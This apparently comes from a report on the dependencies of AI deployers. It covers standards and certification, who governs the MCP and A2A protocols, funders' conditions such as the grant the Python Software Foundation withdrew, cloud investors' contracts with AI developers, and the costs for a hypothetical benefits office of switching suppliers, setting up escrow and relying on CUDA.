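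The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework groups its advice under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation might map who could suffer from a wrong answer, measure how often wrong answers occur and then decide what to do about them. NIST doesn't certify organisations that use the framework, and it can't fine anyone. In July 2024 it published a profile that applies the framework to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. In early 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation began work on standards for AI agents, which are programs in which a model chooses and carries out a series of steps, such as searching for a file and then writing a letter about it.

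| | Harmonised standard | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves it | National standards bodies, then the Commission by citing it | National standards bodies worldwide | NIST |
| What a follower gets | Presumption of meeting the parts of the AI Act it covers | A certificate, after an audit | No certificate, but a legal defence in some places |

### How a voluntary standard becomes hard to refuse

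All of these documents are voluntary, including EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001, and a provider can comply with the Act without using either standard. But a small provider that chooses its own method has to explain it to every customer, auditor and authority that asks, and each may want a different explanation.

Customers are often the first to ask for compliance with a standard. A ministry that buys an assistant for forty benefits offices can require bidders to follow EN 18286. EU procurement law obliges the ministry to accept an equivalent, but the bidder has to prove the equivalence, perhaps in the three weeks before the tender closes. Most bidders will find it cheaper to follow the standard. Large companies make similar demands of their suppliers and have no duty to accept equivalents, so a contractor can need a certificate even if it never deals with a public authority.

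Audits also encourage contractors to follow published standards. An auditor needs criteria, and a published list of requirements is easier to defend than personal judgment. If a contractor's records do not follow the list, the auditor has to spend extra days checking whether they meet the same requirements, and the contractor pays for that time.

Insurers have begun to add to the pressure on companies to follow standards. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI from general liability cover. A company that wants the cover back has to persuade an underwriter that it manages the risk, and certification against a standard is convenient evidence. The start-up AIUC publishes its own standard for AI agents, has agents audited against it and offers insurance for those that pass.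 No legislator or national standards body approved AIUC's standard, but a deployer whose customers insist on insured agents may still have to follow it.

Laws can also reward companies for following a standard without requiring them to. A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. A lawyer would probably advise any company operating there to adopt such a framework and keep records of its compliance.

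### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) became hard to avoid even though no law or certificate required it and no government asked for it. Anthropic released it in November 2024 as a common way to connect AI models to files, databases and other software. Until then, developers usually wrote a separate connector for each pairing of an application with a system, so connecting five AI applications to twenty business systems could require a hundred connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and each system needs only one piece of connecting software, for a total of twenty-five.

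At the benefits office, a programmer would write a small program called an MCP server to handle requests for the case files. The server might offer two functions, one to find an application by its number and one to list the attached documents. The assistant's software contains an MCP client, which gets the list of functions from the server and passes their descriptions to the model. If a caseworker asks about a missing payslip, the model picks a function, the client sends the request and the server returns the list of documents. The model never gets direct access to the database. The office can remove a function or require a caseworker's approval before each use, regardless of who trained the model.

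Anthropic's applications supported MCP first. OpenAI announced support in March 2025, followed by Google in April and Microsoft in May. None of them had to adopt it, but software companies were already writing MCP servers, and an AI application that could use them gained hundreds of connections with little work. Each new application that supported MCP then gave software companies another reason to write a server.

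In December 2025 Anthropic gave the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund within the Linux Foundation, which also hosts PyTorch and vLLM. Anthropic founded the fund with OpenAI and the payments company Block, which also contributed software. At the time Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public MCP servers and over 97 million monthly downloads of the programming kits for building clients and servers. Few protocols have spread so far in their first year, although downloads are a poor guide to the number of users, since an automated system may fetch the same package every time it rebuilds a program.

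#### Who can change the specification

The foundation's governing board, on which paying member companies have seats, decides on the budget, new members and which projects to accept, but not on the design of MCP. The protocol kept its own technical rules when it joined the foundation. Those rules give authority to individuals, reserve no seats for companies, and let maintainers keep their positions if they change employers.

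Anyone may propose a change to MCP, but a maintainer must sponsor it. A group of core maintainers from several companies discusses the proposal and votes on it. Someone must build a working example before the proposal becomes final. The lead maintainers can veto any decision. At the time of the transfer, they were David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, who had created MCP at Anthropic.

Anthropic gave up the name and formal ownership, but the protocol's two creators kept final authority over its contents. This may well be good for quality, since a specification with two careful editors is often more coherent than one a committee negotiates line by line. However, the transfer alone did little to change whose ideas went into the next version. The main protection against a self-serving veto is that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, which together have far more users than Anthropic, could develop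 their own version of the protocol.

#### How a breaking change reaches a deployed tool

MCP versions are named by date, and a new date means at least one change is incompatible with the previous version. In versions published before 2026, a client began each connection by stating the version it wanted to use. If the server supported that version, it accepted; otherwise, it proposed another. If the client couldn't use the proposed version either, it was supposed to disconnect.

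The version of 26 March 2025 let a client bundle several requests into one message. The version of 18 June, released twelve weeks later, removed this feature. The March version also replaced the method clients used to reach servers over the internet, so server operators who still wanted to accept older clients had to run both methods.

When a new version of a protocol is published, a server that a benefits office wrote for the old version keeps working as long as the assistant's client still supports that version. The connection fails when the company behind the client drops that support, perhaps a year later, in a routine update. The office can delay the update if it runs its own client, but not if it uses a finished chatbot, because the chatbot's developer runs the client and updates it for all customers at once.

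The core maintainers decide what the next version of the protocol contains, but a handful of companies with popular applications determine how long the old one remains useful. These companies can also make parts of the protocol irrelevant by never supporting them. For example, if the specification describes a way for a server to request input from the user, but the caseworker's client doesn't support it, the office has to manage without that function.

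### Agent2Agent

Google announced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 with more than fifty partner companies. A2A connects agents to each other, including agents from different organisations, whereas MCP connects a model to tools. The benefits office's agent could use A2A to have a tax authority's agent confirm an applicant's income. It would first read the tax agent's "agent card", a file that lists what that agent can do and how to reach it, then send the task and wait for the result. Neither organisation would have to show the other its model, instructions or internal tools.

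Google transferred A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, eleven weeks after announcing it. Later that summer, IBM merged its work on a similar protocol into A2A. The project's technical steering committee had eight seats, one each for Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Cisco, Salesforce, SAP, ServiceNow and IBM.

Formally, Google gave up more control over A2A than Anthropic did over MCP, because Google has one vote among eight and no veto. A2A's arrangement has a different weakness, which is that all eight voters are large sellers of software or cloud services and organisations that only use agents have no seat. Under MCP's rules, a programmer from a public authority could in principle become a core maintainer through good work, although few authorities would pay for the time this would take.

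The long list of partners at A2A's launch is also weaker evidence of commitment than MCP's early growth was. A company that has written and maintained a server has spent money on the protocol and will lose some of it if the protocol disappears, while a launch partner may have done no more than let its logo appear in an announcement.

### Whom a shared protocol helps

A shared protocol gives a deployer more freedom if the deployer controls its own side of the connection and several independent products work on the other. With MCP, the benefits office can write its case-file server once and use it with Claude this year and a GPT model next year. Before MCP, it would have had to rewrite the connector. The protocol makes changing suppliers easier, but the office must still test the new model, which is more work than rewriting the connector.

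The firm whose product inspired the protocol still has advantages. Its engineers understand the design best, its applications usually support new features first, and its product shapes how people understand the protocol's purpose. A competitor whose agents work differently has to adapt them or argue for a change to the protocol. Anthropic probably gained some of these advantages from MCP.

Anthropic gained less than it might have, because it opened the protocol early and larger rivals adopted it. In 2024 OpenAI had many more users than Anthropic, and software companies that could afford to build only one connector would have built it for ChatGPT. A shared format removed OpenAI's advantage. This is a common reason for a smaller firm to give a standard away. Here Anthropic's interests coincided with those of deployers, but they would coincide less if Anthropic became the largest supplier.

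A company can also use an open protocol and add features that work only in its own product. OpenAI did this in October 2025, when it let developers build small applications inside ChatGPT. The connection used MCP, but the part that displayed buttons and forms was OpenAI's own, so for a few months forms built this way worked only in ChatGPT. Developers from OpenAI, Anthropic and an independent project then worked on a common extension, which became an official MCP extension in January 2026. Deployers benefited because OpenAI chose to share the design, which MCP's rules could not have compelled it to do.

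A protocol also does not oblige a supplier to connect to anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic both keep directories of connectors they have reviewed, and each decides which ones to list. A contractor's server can fully follow the MCP specification and still not appear in the menu that caseworkers see. The office could add the server by hand if its subscription allows custom connectors.

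## Funders and the conditions they set

Reviewing code for vLLM, editing the Model Context Protocol and serving on a standards committee all take working hours, but most people who benefit from this work don't pay for it. The organisations that do pay can rarely log in to a running system. Their influence depends on what the recipient would have to give up without the money.

### How payment turns into control

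The ministry that finances the benefits office's assistant can attach conditions before launch, for example that the office must publish its error rates. After launch, the ministry's greatest power is that it can decline to renew the grant. The assistant costs money as long as caseworkers use it, because somebody has to pay for the API or the machines, test each new model version and handle support calls when it breaks. If the grant covers eighteen months, the office has to cover these costs from its own budget from the nineteenth month or switch the assistant off. The contract doesn't protect the office, because the ministry can decline to renew without breaching it once it has paid everything it promised.

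A cloud company might offer the office free computing credits instead. Credits can make a pilot almost free, but the office can spend them only on that company's machines. The office's programmer will probably store the data and fine-tune the model there, and use that cloud's tools for the logs. When the credits run out, the office either pays the normal price or rebuilds part of the assistant elsewhere.

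An employer that pays a maintainer's salary has influence over the project, even without any formal right over it. For example, one named person is responsible for the security of vLLM. If that person's employer moved them to a commercial product, the maintainer could still approve security fixes, but might only have time to do so at weekends.

### What membership fees buy

Companies can also pay for a seat on a foundation's board. The Linux Foundation, which hosts PyTorch, vLLM and both agent protocols, has long charged $500,000 a year for Platinum membership and $100,000 for Gold, while Silver starts at a few thousand dollars for small companies. Each Platinum member appoints a director, and Gold and Silver members share a few elected seats. A company that wants a seat at the PyTorch Foundation has to join the Linux Foundation and pay a separate PyTorch fee.

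At the PyTorch Foundation, the holders of these seats vote on the budget and on dismissing the lead maintainer, but not on code. The budget can still affect the code. Suppose the maintainers want to test every change on a less common type of chip, and the board declines to pay for the test machines. The maintainers can still support the chip, but they will only find out that a change has broken it when a user complains. A benefits office that runs its model on such chips has no seat and would struggle to justify the fee for one.

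### The grant that the Python Software Foundation refused

The Python Software Foundation (PSF) looks after Python, the programming language in which most AI software is written, and runs the package registry PyPI. PyTorch and TensorFlow, two frameworks for building models, rely heavily on Python, according to It's FOSS's *After Rejecting US Government's Aid Over DEI*. Deployers install vLLM, LiteLLM and thousands of smaller packages from PyPI. Yet the foundation's annual budget is less than $6 million, according to *The PSF has withdrawn a $1.5 million proposal*, which Willison wrote as a member of its board.

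In January 2025 the foundation applied to the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US agency that funds research, under a programme for open-source software security. It was the foundation's first application for government money. The agency recommended a grant of $1.5 million over two years to address what Harihareswara, quoting the foundation, calls "structural vulnerabilities in Python and PyPI". The plans included automatically screening packages as people upload them.

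The final terms required the foundation to affirm that it did not and would not run programmes that "advance or promote DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion], or discriminatory equity ideology in violation" of federal anti-discrimination law. Techzine's *Python Foundation declines substantial grant* reports that the condition covered everything the foundation did during the grant, including work funded by others, and that the NSF could reclaim money it had already paid if it found a violation.

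The clause can be read in two ways. If the reference to federal law applies to the whole sentence, the clause forbids only what is already illegal. If it applies only to "discriminatory equity ideology", any programme to promote diversity would break the condition, and support for a diverse community is part of the PSF's stated mission. The foundation would have had to guess which reading the agency would adopt, and might have found out only after spending the money. Had the NSF paid in equal instalments and found a violation after eighteen months, the foundation would have had to repay $1.125 million, about a fifth of its annual budget. Most of that would already have gone on salaries, which the foundation could not reasonably have asked its staff to return.

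The Python Software Foundation's board voted unanimously to withdraw the application, and the foundation announced this in October 2025. In *The PSF has withdrawn a $1.5 million proposal*, staff describe the choice as putting the community and its shared values ahead of new revenue. The financial risk alone might have justified the same decision. Supporters responded with donations, but small gifts are a poor basis for hiring engineers for two years.

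On 13 January 2026 the Python Software Foundation announced a donation of the same size from Anthropic, $1.5 million over two years, mainly for security. The plans again include tools that automatically review every upload to PyPI, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic backs Python Software Foundation security work with $1.5 million*, whereas the registry had mostly checked packages after somebody reported them. The foundation also wants to collect known malware to help design the tools. Such tools might stop uploads like the malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026 before anybody installs them.

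Willison (2026) notes in *Anthropic invests $1.5 million in the Python Software Foundation* that the PSF did not have to give up its diversity work to get Anthropic's money, and that some of the money supports the foundation's running costs. Anthropic uses Python heavily and gains from a safer registry whether or not it gets anything else in return. But $750,000 a year is at least an eighth of the foundation's budget. Screening software needs constant maintenance because attackers learn to avoid it, so the foundation will need either a renewal or another donor by early 2028. Anthropic could then have considerable influence without having written a condition like the NSF's.

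### A health service that closed in Rwanda

Babyl, a telephone health service in Rwanda, lost its funding after people had begun to rely on it. The British company Babylon started the service in 2016. Patients could reach a nurse or doctor with a basic mobile phone, and more than two million people registered. The Gates Foundation supported the work, and in 2020 the Rwandan government signed a ten-year agreement for the public health insurance scheme to cover consultations. Babylon later added an AI triage tool, which helped staff assess callers' symptoms and decide what care they needed.

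Public insurance and charity paid only part of the cost. Babylon's investors covered its losses and paid for its engineers. The company collapsed in August 2023. A buyer took over its British business, but the Rwandan service closed three years into the ten-year agreement. Patients who had consulted a nurse by phone had to go back to visiting health centres.

Rwanda's government had an agreement, an insurance scheme to pay for consultations and plenty of patients. To keep the triage tool running, it would also have needed the right to use the software, a host, engineers who understood the code and clinicians to update the tool for local diseases. Babylon had supplied all of these, and no other organisation stepped in to pay for them. When investors stopped covering the losses of Babylon, a London company, Rwanda lost the service without anyone having to decide that it should.

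### Cloud companies as investors

In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, began to examine large technology companies' investments in AI developers. It ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to answer questions about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. By the time the agency published its findings, Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion.

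The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) draws on the companies' confidential documents up to September 2024. To protect trade secrets, it often does not name the company that held a particular right. It is a staff report, not a legal or economic analysis, and two commissioners dissented from it in part (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*).

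The contracts required the developers to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud, which the FTC calls circular spending. This reduces the investor's risk because much of the money comes back as revenue. One cloud company also reasoned in an internal document that if its partner failed, it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself. In return, developers got discounts, some much larger than the cloud companies advertised.

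Some investors also had rights over decisions and information. At least one agreement let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. One cloud company saw its partner's weekly revenue trends. At least one developer had to keep the models on its partner's cloud level with those on its own API, so it could not launch a new model on its API first or keep a substantially better one for its direct customers. A benefits office that bought the model through the cloud would have gained from this rule, but would have had no say if the two companies later dropped the rule.

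#### OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI's contracts have changed a lot since the FTC collected its documents. Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider since 2019. In October 2025 Microsoft received a 27% stake in the restructured company, and OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's Azure cloud services, according to Neowin's *OpenAI goes multi-cloud as Microsoft agreement shifts to non-exclusive*. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion contract for Amazon's cloud. Index.vn also reports an April memo in which OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, complained that the Microsoft partnership limited OpenAI's reach among business customers.

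On 27 April, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI could now sell all its products through any cloud provider. New products still launch on Azure first, unless Microsoft cannot support what they need and chooses not to. Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models until 2032 and a share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total. Its exclusivity ended about two months after Amazon, a rival cloud company, had offered OpenAI a large investment. The timing suggests that Amazon's money helped OpenAI renegotiate, although Microsoft said the change simplified the partnership and gave both companies flexibility.

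#### Anthropic, Amazon and Google

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 made many of its contract terms public. Amazon had invested about $18 billion and committed up to $15 billion more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* reports that the additional money comes in $5 billion installments, each tied to a milestone in computing capacity. Amazon's shares carry no votes, and it has no seat or observer on Anthropic's board.

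After the listing, Amazon held 14.7% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. The founders' special share has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a separate trust can elect a majority of the board. Thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports that non-voting shares become ordinary voting shares when sold. A buyer could therefore vote the non-voting shares that Amazon could not. An earlier agreement capped Amazon's stake at 12% but let Amazon waive the cap.

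Anthropic's spending commitments to its investors constrain it more than their shares do. It must spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036 and pay the difference if it uses less. It can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach. It also owes Google at least $114.5 billion through 2033 and Microsoft $44.9 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. If Google's chips suited a future Claude model much better than Amazon's, Anthropic could train it on them, but it would still have to pay Amazon.

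Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases totalled about $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion was due within a year of 30 September 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that pace, slightly less than the payments due. Anthropic is in no immediate danger, since it had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments in June and raised more in the listing. But it made these commitments on the assumption that sales would keep growing, and 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which bill the customers, keep a fee and pass on the rest. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) calculates that the fee was about 16 cents per dollar of these sales in 2025.

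Anthropic argues that these partners let it reach customers faster than any single organisation could alone. In the same filing, it warns that relying on a few of them could create conflicts of interest and harm its access to computing power. The table separates the rights on record from the influence people commonly infer from them.

| Arrangement | On record | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | Amazon and Google own large stakes without votes | Anthropic's managers avoid decisions that these shareholders would dislike |
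| Minimum spending | Anthropic pays for capacity even if it does not use it | Anthropic designs its models around the investors' chips |
| Staged financing | Amazon pays further sums as computing capacity grows | Amazon could delay a payment to win an argument |
| Sales through clouds | The cloud companies bill customers and see Anthropic's prices | They steer customers towards their own models |

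All four inferences are plausible, but none of these accounts describes Amazon or Google using its money to change a particular Claude model. The investors also have reasons for restraint. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon booked $16.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026 from the rising value of its stake, and it would lose some of that if it damaged Anthropic. Its influence is more likely to affect smaller choices, such as which chips Anthropic's engineers optimise first or whose customers get capacity when it is scarce. Customers would find such choices very hard to detect.

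### Public money for maintenance

Governments can also pay for shared software without buying a stake in it. Germany set up the Sovereign Tech Fund in 2022 and later turned it into the Sovereign Tech Agency. The agency commissions work such as security reviews, better testing and repairs to old code on software that many other programs depend on. By 2025 it had committed more than €20 million to about 60 projects. The desktop software GNOME received €1 million, and FFmpeg, which many AI systems use to read audio and video, received about €158,000. The agency also started a fellowship that pays individual maintainers, some of whom look after several projects.

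A maintainer who takes such a commission agrees to finish specified work, and the agency gets neither equity nor a vote on the roadmap. The German government also has no competing product to favour. It can fund libraries that companies would neglect because no company gains an advantage over its competitors from them, although all of the companies would suffer if the libraries failed.

The sums are small, however. Spread evenly, €20 million across 60 projects is about €330,000 each, enough for three or four engineers for a year. Investors put several times the agency's total into Inferact, the start-up that some of vLLM's creators founded. A commission for a security review doesn't pay for the person who answers bug reports two years later, and the agency does not host AI services or pay to run them. It also depends on the federal budget, so a new government could end the support, as a company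 could. Still, for a project with one tired maintainer, having both a German commission and a company's sponsorship is much safer than having only one.

### Why funders set conditions

Funders have good reasons to attach conditions to their money. A ministry that pays for an assistant has to explain to taxpayers what they got for it, and an office that has already received the whole sum has less reason to fix an embarrassing error. Paying in stages lets the ministry stop a failing project before paying for all of it. Conditions can also protect people who take no part in the negotiation. The Gates Foundation, for example, expects its grantees to make funded products available at an affordable price to people in lower-income countries, which a company seeking investors might otherwise treat as optional.

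Funding conditions that cover a whole organisation are not unusual. Since 1988, US civil rights law has applied to all the activities of universities and many other recipients of federal money, even if the money supports only one department. Otherwise, a university could accept federal money for one laboratory and still discriminate in the departments it funds itself. The NSF could make a similar argument for the breadth of its clause.

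That argument is weaker when applied to the clause's wording. Congress passed the civil rights laws, and courts have spent decades settling what they forbid, but the PSF would have had to predict what an agency would count as promoting DEI. Funders can fairly reclaim money after fraud, because the recipient knew it was cheating. When the meaning of a condition is uncertain, however, the power to reclaim money discourages careful organisations from applying and leaves the money to those more willing to take the risk.

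A funder can reduce this problem by tying conditions to the work it pays for and stating what counts as a breach before the first payment. For the benefits office, the ministry might require a test on old case files whenever the model changes, and pay for the caseworkers' time. It might also set aside a year's running costs and require the contractor to deposit the source code with a third party, so that the office could keep the assistant running if the contractor failed. These conditions would make the assistant more expensive at the start, and a ministry with a fixed budget might have to equip thirty-five offices instead of forty.

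## Why dependence lasts after deployment, and what reduces it

The benefits office can switch its contract from one model developer to another in a day, but its assistant will take much longer to be ready. Someone has to rewrite the instructions, test the new model on old case files and warn caseworkers about its particular mistakes. A deployer's switching cost is whatever it must spend or lose to replace a supplier. If that cost is high, the supplier can raise its prices or offer worse terms and still keep the customer.

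### What a move would cost the benefits office

Suppose the assistant now handles 12 workflows, such as checking for missing documents, summarising appeals and drafting letters to landlords. Moving each one to another developer's model takes 5 person-days of rework and 8 of testing. The whole move therefore takes 156 person-days and costs $124,800 at $800 a day. The office would probably also run both systems side by side for a few weeks, paying two suppliers and having caseworkers compare the answers.

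If the office expects to use the new model for two years, the move costs $5,200 a month over that period. The office saves money only if a competitor charges over $5,200 a month less than the present supplier. If the office now pays $3,000 a month, it would lose money by switching even if the competitor were free.

Switching developers adds less work when the current developer retires the old model, because the office then has to test a successor anyway. Testing accounts for 96 of the 156 days, so choosing a different developer adds at most the 60 days of rework, or $48,000, and less if the old developer's new model also needs new instructions. A retirement notice is therefore a good occasion to compare suppliers, if it comes early enough. With 60 days' notice, the office would need nearly four people working full time to finish the move.

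### Instructions written for one model

Over a year or two, the office's programmer will have added dozens of small corrections to the assistant's instructions, each to fix a mistake this particular model made. One might tell it not to count a bank statement as a payslip. A different model may not need that correction, or may apply it too broadly and reject bank statements that the office accepts. The surrounding software may also depend on exactly how the first model formats a list or requests a file.

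A routing layer makes it easier to change model suppliers. It is a program on the deployer's own machines that sits between the application and several models. The application sends every request to the router in one format. The router picks a model, adds the instructions written for that model, and translates the request into the format its API requires. It then converts the answer into a common format. If the first supplier returns an error, the router can send the same request to a second. LiteLLM, the library whose release keys attackers obtained in March 2026, does much of this.

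Setting up a router is fairly cheap compared with keeping the second model ready. Testing all 12 workflows on the second model takes 96 days and costs $76,800, and the office has to repeat at least some of those tests whenever the second supplier changes its model. Without the tests, the router would send applicants' files to a model that nobody at the office has checked during an outage. A small office might prepare the second model for only the three workflows it cannot suspend, which takes 39 days and costs $31,200, and do the rest by hand during an outage.

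A router also has drawbacks. It holds the API keys for every supplier, so anyone who breaks into it gets all of them. If it fails, the assistant stops even though both models are working. It can't reproduce a feature that only one supplier offers, so an office that wants to be able to switch within minutes has to give up such features or write a substitute.

### Logs and test cases held by the supplier

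The best record of how the assistant has performed may be on the supplier's website, where some developers let customers store requests, review answers and run tests. If the office has no other copy, closing the account could delete the evidence it needs to judge a replacement.

A good test set takes time to build. Suppose the office has 500 old case files, each with a correct answer that an experienced caseworker wrote. If a model gets 95% of them right, the margin of error is about two percentage points. With 50 files it would be about six, too wide to distinguish a good replacement from a mediocre one. At 15 minutes a file, writing the 500 answers takes nearly 16 working days, so losing them would add about $12,500 to the cost of moving to another model.

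The remedy is for the office to keep a copy of the logs on its own machines, in a common file format, and to get a contractual right to export whatever the supplier stores. Storage costs little, but the logs contain people's incomes, illnesses and family circumstances, so the office has to protect them, limit who can read them and delete them once it has no reason to keep them. Removing names and addresses lowers the risk but makes the test less realistic for an assistant that has to match names across documents.

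Exported logs record the old model's answers but not the reasons for them. Developers' terms also commonly restrict the use of outputs to train competing models, so the office should check the terms before it fine-tunes another model on two years of answers.

### Fine-tuned models that cannot be exported

A fine-tuned model creates a stronger dependence, because the office may be unable to move it elsewhere even if the supplier is willing to help. In a common method called low-rank adaptation, the supplier leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small file of corrections, called an adapter. One table of weights in a model might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. The adapter can store two smaller tables, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which are multiplied together to produce a correction for every number in the original. The two tables contain 65,536 numbers,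 about 0.4% as many as the original.

An adapter is a small file that is easy to export, but it works only with the base model the supplier trained it for. If that model is proprietary, an office that receives the adapter has only a set of changes to weights it doesn't have.

The office can keep its training examples so that another supplier can use them to train a different model. It can also fine-tune an open-weight model from the start and keep both the base weights and the adapter. This requires someone who can run the training, and the open model may do worse on difficult files. The office would also have to train a new adapter each time it moved to a newer base model. Before paying for fine-tuning, it should check whether better instructions and a few worked examples would do nearly as well, since it can move both to another supplier.

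### Local copies and escrow

An office that normally uses a proprietary API can keep a copy of an open model's weights as a backup. A small model on one server might be able to sort incoming documents by type, which would save caseworkers some time while the main service was down. The office has to buy or rent the server, install updates and test the model in advance. A backup left untouched for two years may no longer work with the office's other software.

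The parties can use escrow for material that the supplier won't hand over in advance. The supplier deposits the material with an independent company, the escrow agent, which releases it to the customer if an agreed event occurs, such as the supplier's bankruptcy. For the benefits office, the deposit should contain the contractor's source code, the instructions for building the application and any fine-tuned weights the contractor is allowed to share. The contractor should update the deposit with every release. Someone should also try to build a working assistant from it, because a deposit with a missing file is of little use after the contractor's staff have left.

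The escrow agent charges a fee, and a proper test takes several days of a programmer's time. Escrow works best for a contractor's application. The developer of a leading proprietary model has little reason to deposit its weights for one benefits office, since a theft or mistaken release could cost it far more than the office will ever pay. The office would also need enough powerful chips to run the model.

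In an escrow agreement, the events that trigger release matter as much as the materials deposited. An agreement that releases the code only after a bankruptcy doesn't help if the supplier stays solvent and doubles its price. Escrow would not have been enough for Rwanda's telephone health service either, because nobody was paying for the staff to run and update Babylon's software.

### Staff skills and rehearsed replacement

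People at the office also learn to work with a particular model. Caseworkers know that the assistant tends to misread handwritten rent receipts, so they check those themselves. A new model may read the receipts correctly but miss the second page of a tenancy agreement, and nobody will be looking for that mistake. After a few years, some caseworkers may never have checked a whole file without the assistant.

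The supplier can help with part of the transition. Morgan Lewis' *AI & Outsourcing Series*, a guide from a law firm, recommends negotiating exit assistance, a transition timetable, and access to documentation and technical specifications at the start. The office pays for this through a higher price or a daily rate for the supplier's engineers. But the promise is of little use if the supplier has gone bankrupt, and its engineers can't teach caseworkers what a competitor's model gets wrong.

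In *Réversibilité numérique*, Galicher, a former IT director for two French education authorities, distinguishes the right to leave a supplier from the ability to do so. He describes an organisation that gets its data back but not all of its configurations, and then has to rebuild the connections to its other applications. Even with a complete file, it may be unable to resume work, because somebody must know how to import the file into the new system, reconnect everything and check the result.

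A rehearsal shows whether the office can do this. On a quiet morning, the IT staff could turn off the main model, switch the urgent workflows to the reserve and have caseworkers process real applications. They would record how long the switch took, which connections failed and how many answers were wrong. If six people spent two days on this twice a year, the 24 person-days would cost $19,200. That is a lot for a small office, so several offices with the same assistant might share one rehearsal.

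A rehearsal cannot cover every kind of failure. Switching to another model on the same cloud doesn't test what happens when the whole cloud account is closed, and a test by the programmer who built the system doesn't show whether anyone else could manage it. The office should have a colleague follow the written instructions at least once while the programmer is on holiday.

### Hardware-specific software and CUDA

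Software can also tie a deployer to one company's chips. The best-known example is CUDA, which Nvidia builds only for its own chips. Nvidia introduced it in 2006 so that programmers could use its graphics chips for general calculations. CUDA includes a compiler, which turns a program into instructions for the chip, and libraries with fast versions of common operations such as multiplying large tables of numbers.

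Most deployers never write CUDA code. When their software asks PyTorch to multiply two tables, PyTorch calls one of Nvidia's libraries, which starts a small program, or kernel, on the chip. AMD offers its own libraries, called ROCm, and PyTorch can use those instead. An office that runs a common open model through PyTorch or vLLM may therefore be able to move to AMD chips with few changes to its own code.

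Moving to other chips is harder when the software contains kernels written for Nvidia's. FlashAttention, for example, moves less data in and out of the chip's main memory, which speeds up the step in which a model relates each word to the others. It first ran on Nvidia's chips, and other programmers had to adapt it for AMD's. AMD has a tool that translates much CUDA source code automatically, but the translated program may be correct but slow because its author arranged the work around the memory of a different chip. Nvidia's licence also forbids users to reverse-engineer the compiled output of its tools to run it on other companies' hardware.

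A deployer can reduce this dependence by choosing software that supports at least two makers' chips, avoiding custom kernels and periodically running its tests on both kinds of chip. This takes extra hardware and staff time, and the deployer may have to do without the fastest software for either chip. The deployer also still depends on the software's maintainers. For example, a deployer on AMD chips can rely on vLLM only as long as its maintainers keep AMD support working.

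A large company can avoid relying solely on CUDA if it can afford specialists for each type of chip, as Anthropic does by running Claude on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. The benefits office can't afford those specialists. If it uses an API, the host deals with CUDA, but the office may still pay more when Nvidia raises its prices and the host can't easily buy elsewhere.

### What a deployer has to control

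No deployer can remove every dependence, so it helps to know which powers it most needs to keep. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) lists six, and defines decision sovereignty as a state's ability to keep authority over all of them. Wei and Shu wrote the list for armed forces after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, but most of the six powers also matter to a benefits office.

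| What to control | At the benefits office | Who controls it with an ordinary API |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Which answers may influence which decisions | The office |
| Routing | Which model or person handles each file | The office, if it has more than one model |
| Versions | When the model changes, and whether the office can go back | Mostly the developer |
| Constraints | What the system refuses, and when it asks a person | The developer and the office |
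| Audit | Records of what the system did | The office, for what it sends and receives |
| Action | Final approval of a decision | The office |

Wei and Shu propose an architecture that treats outside models as replaceable parts. Models produce summaries or suggestions in a common format. A state-owned layer then chooses between models, applies its own restrictions, records each step and sends important cases to a person for approval. The design also needs a degraded mode, which is a plan for working with fewer functions when a model is unavailable. They suggest asking before a purchase whether the work could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed a certification.

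The paper points out that having a person in the loop is not enough, because a caseworker may approve every decision and still depend heavily on the developer, whose model determines which documents the caseworker sees as missing. The argument is convincing, but the paper describes its proposed architecture as conceptual, does not test it in the field and leaves out implementation details as trade secrets. Its claims about resilience are therefore unproven and would be difficult for outsiders to check.

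Control over constraints is the hardest power to keep. The office can add a rule that the assistant must never recommend rejecting an application, but it can't remove a refusal that the developer trained into the model. It can only send the request to another model or to a person. Wei and Shu treat suppliers' restrictions mainly as a limit on the state. But a developer's refusal may protect the people affected by a system from a careless or abusive authority, so they don't necessarily gain when the deployer controls all six powers.

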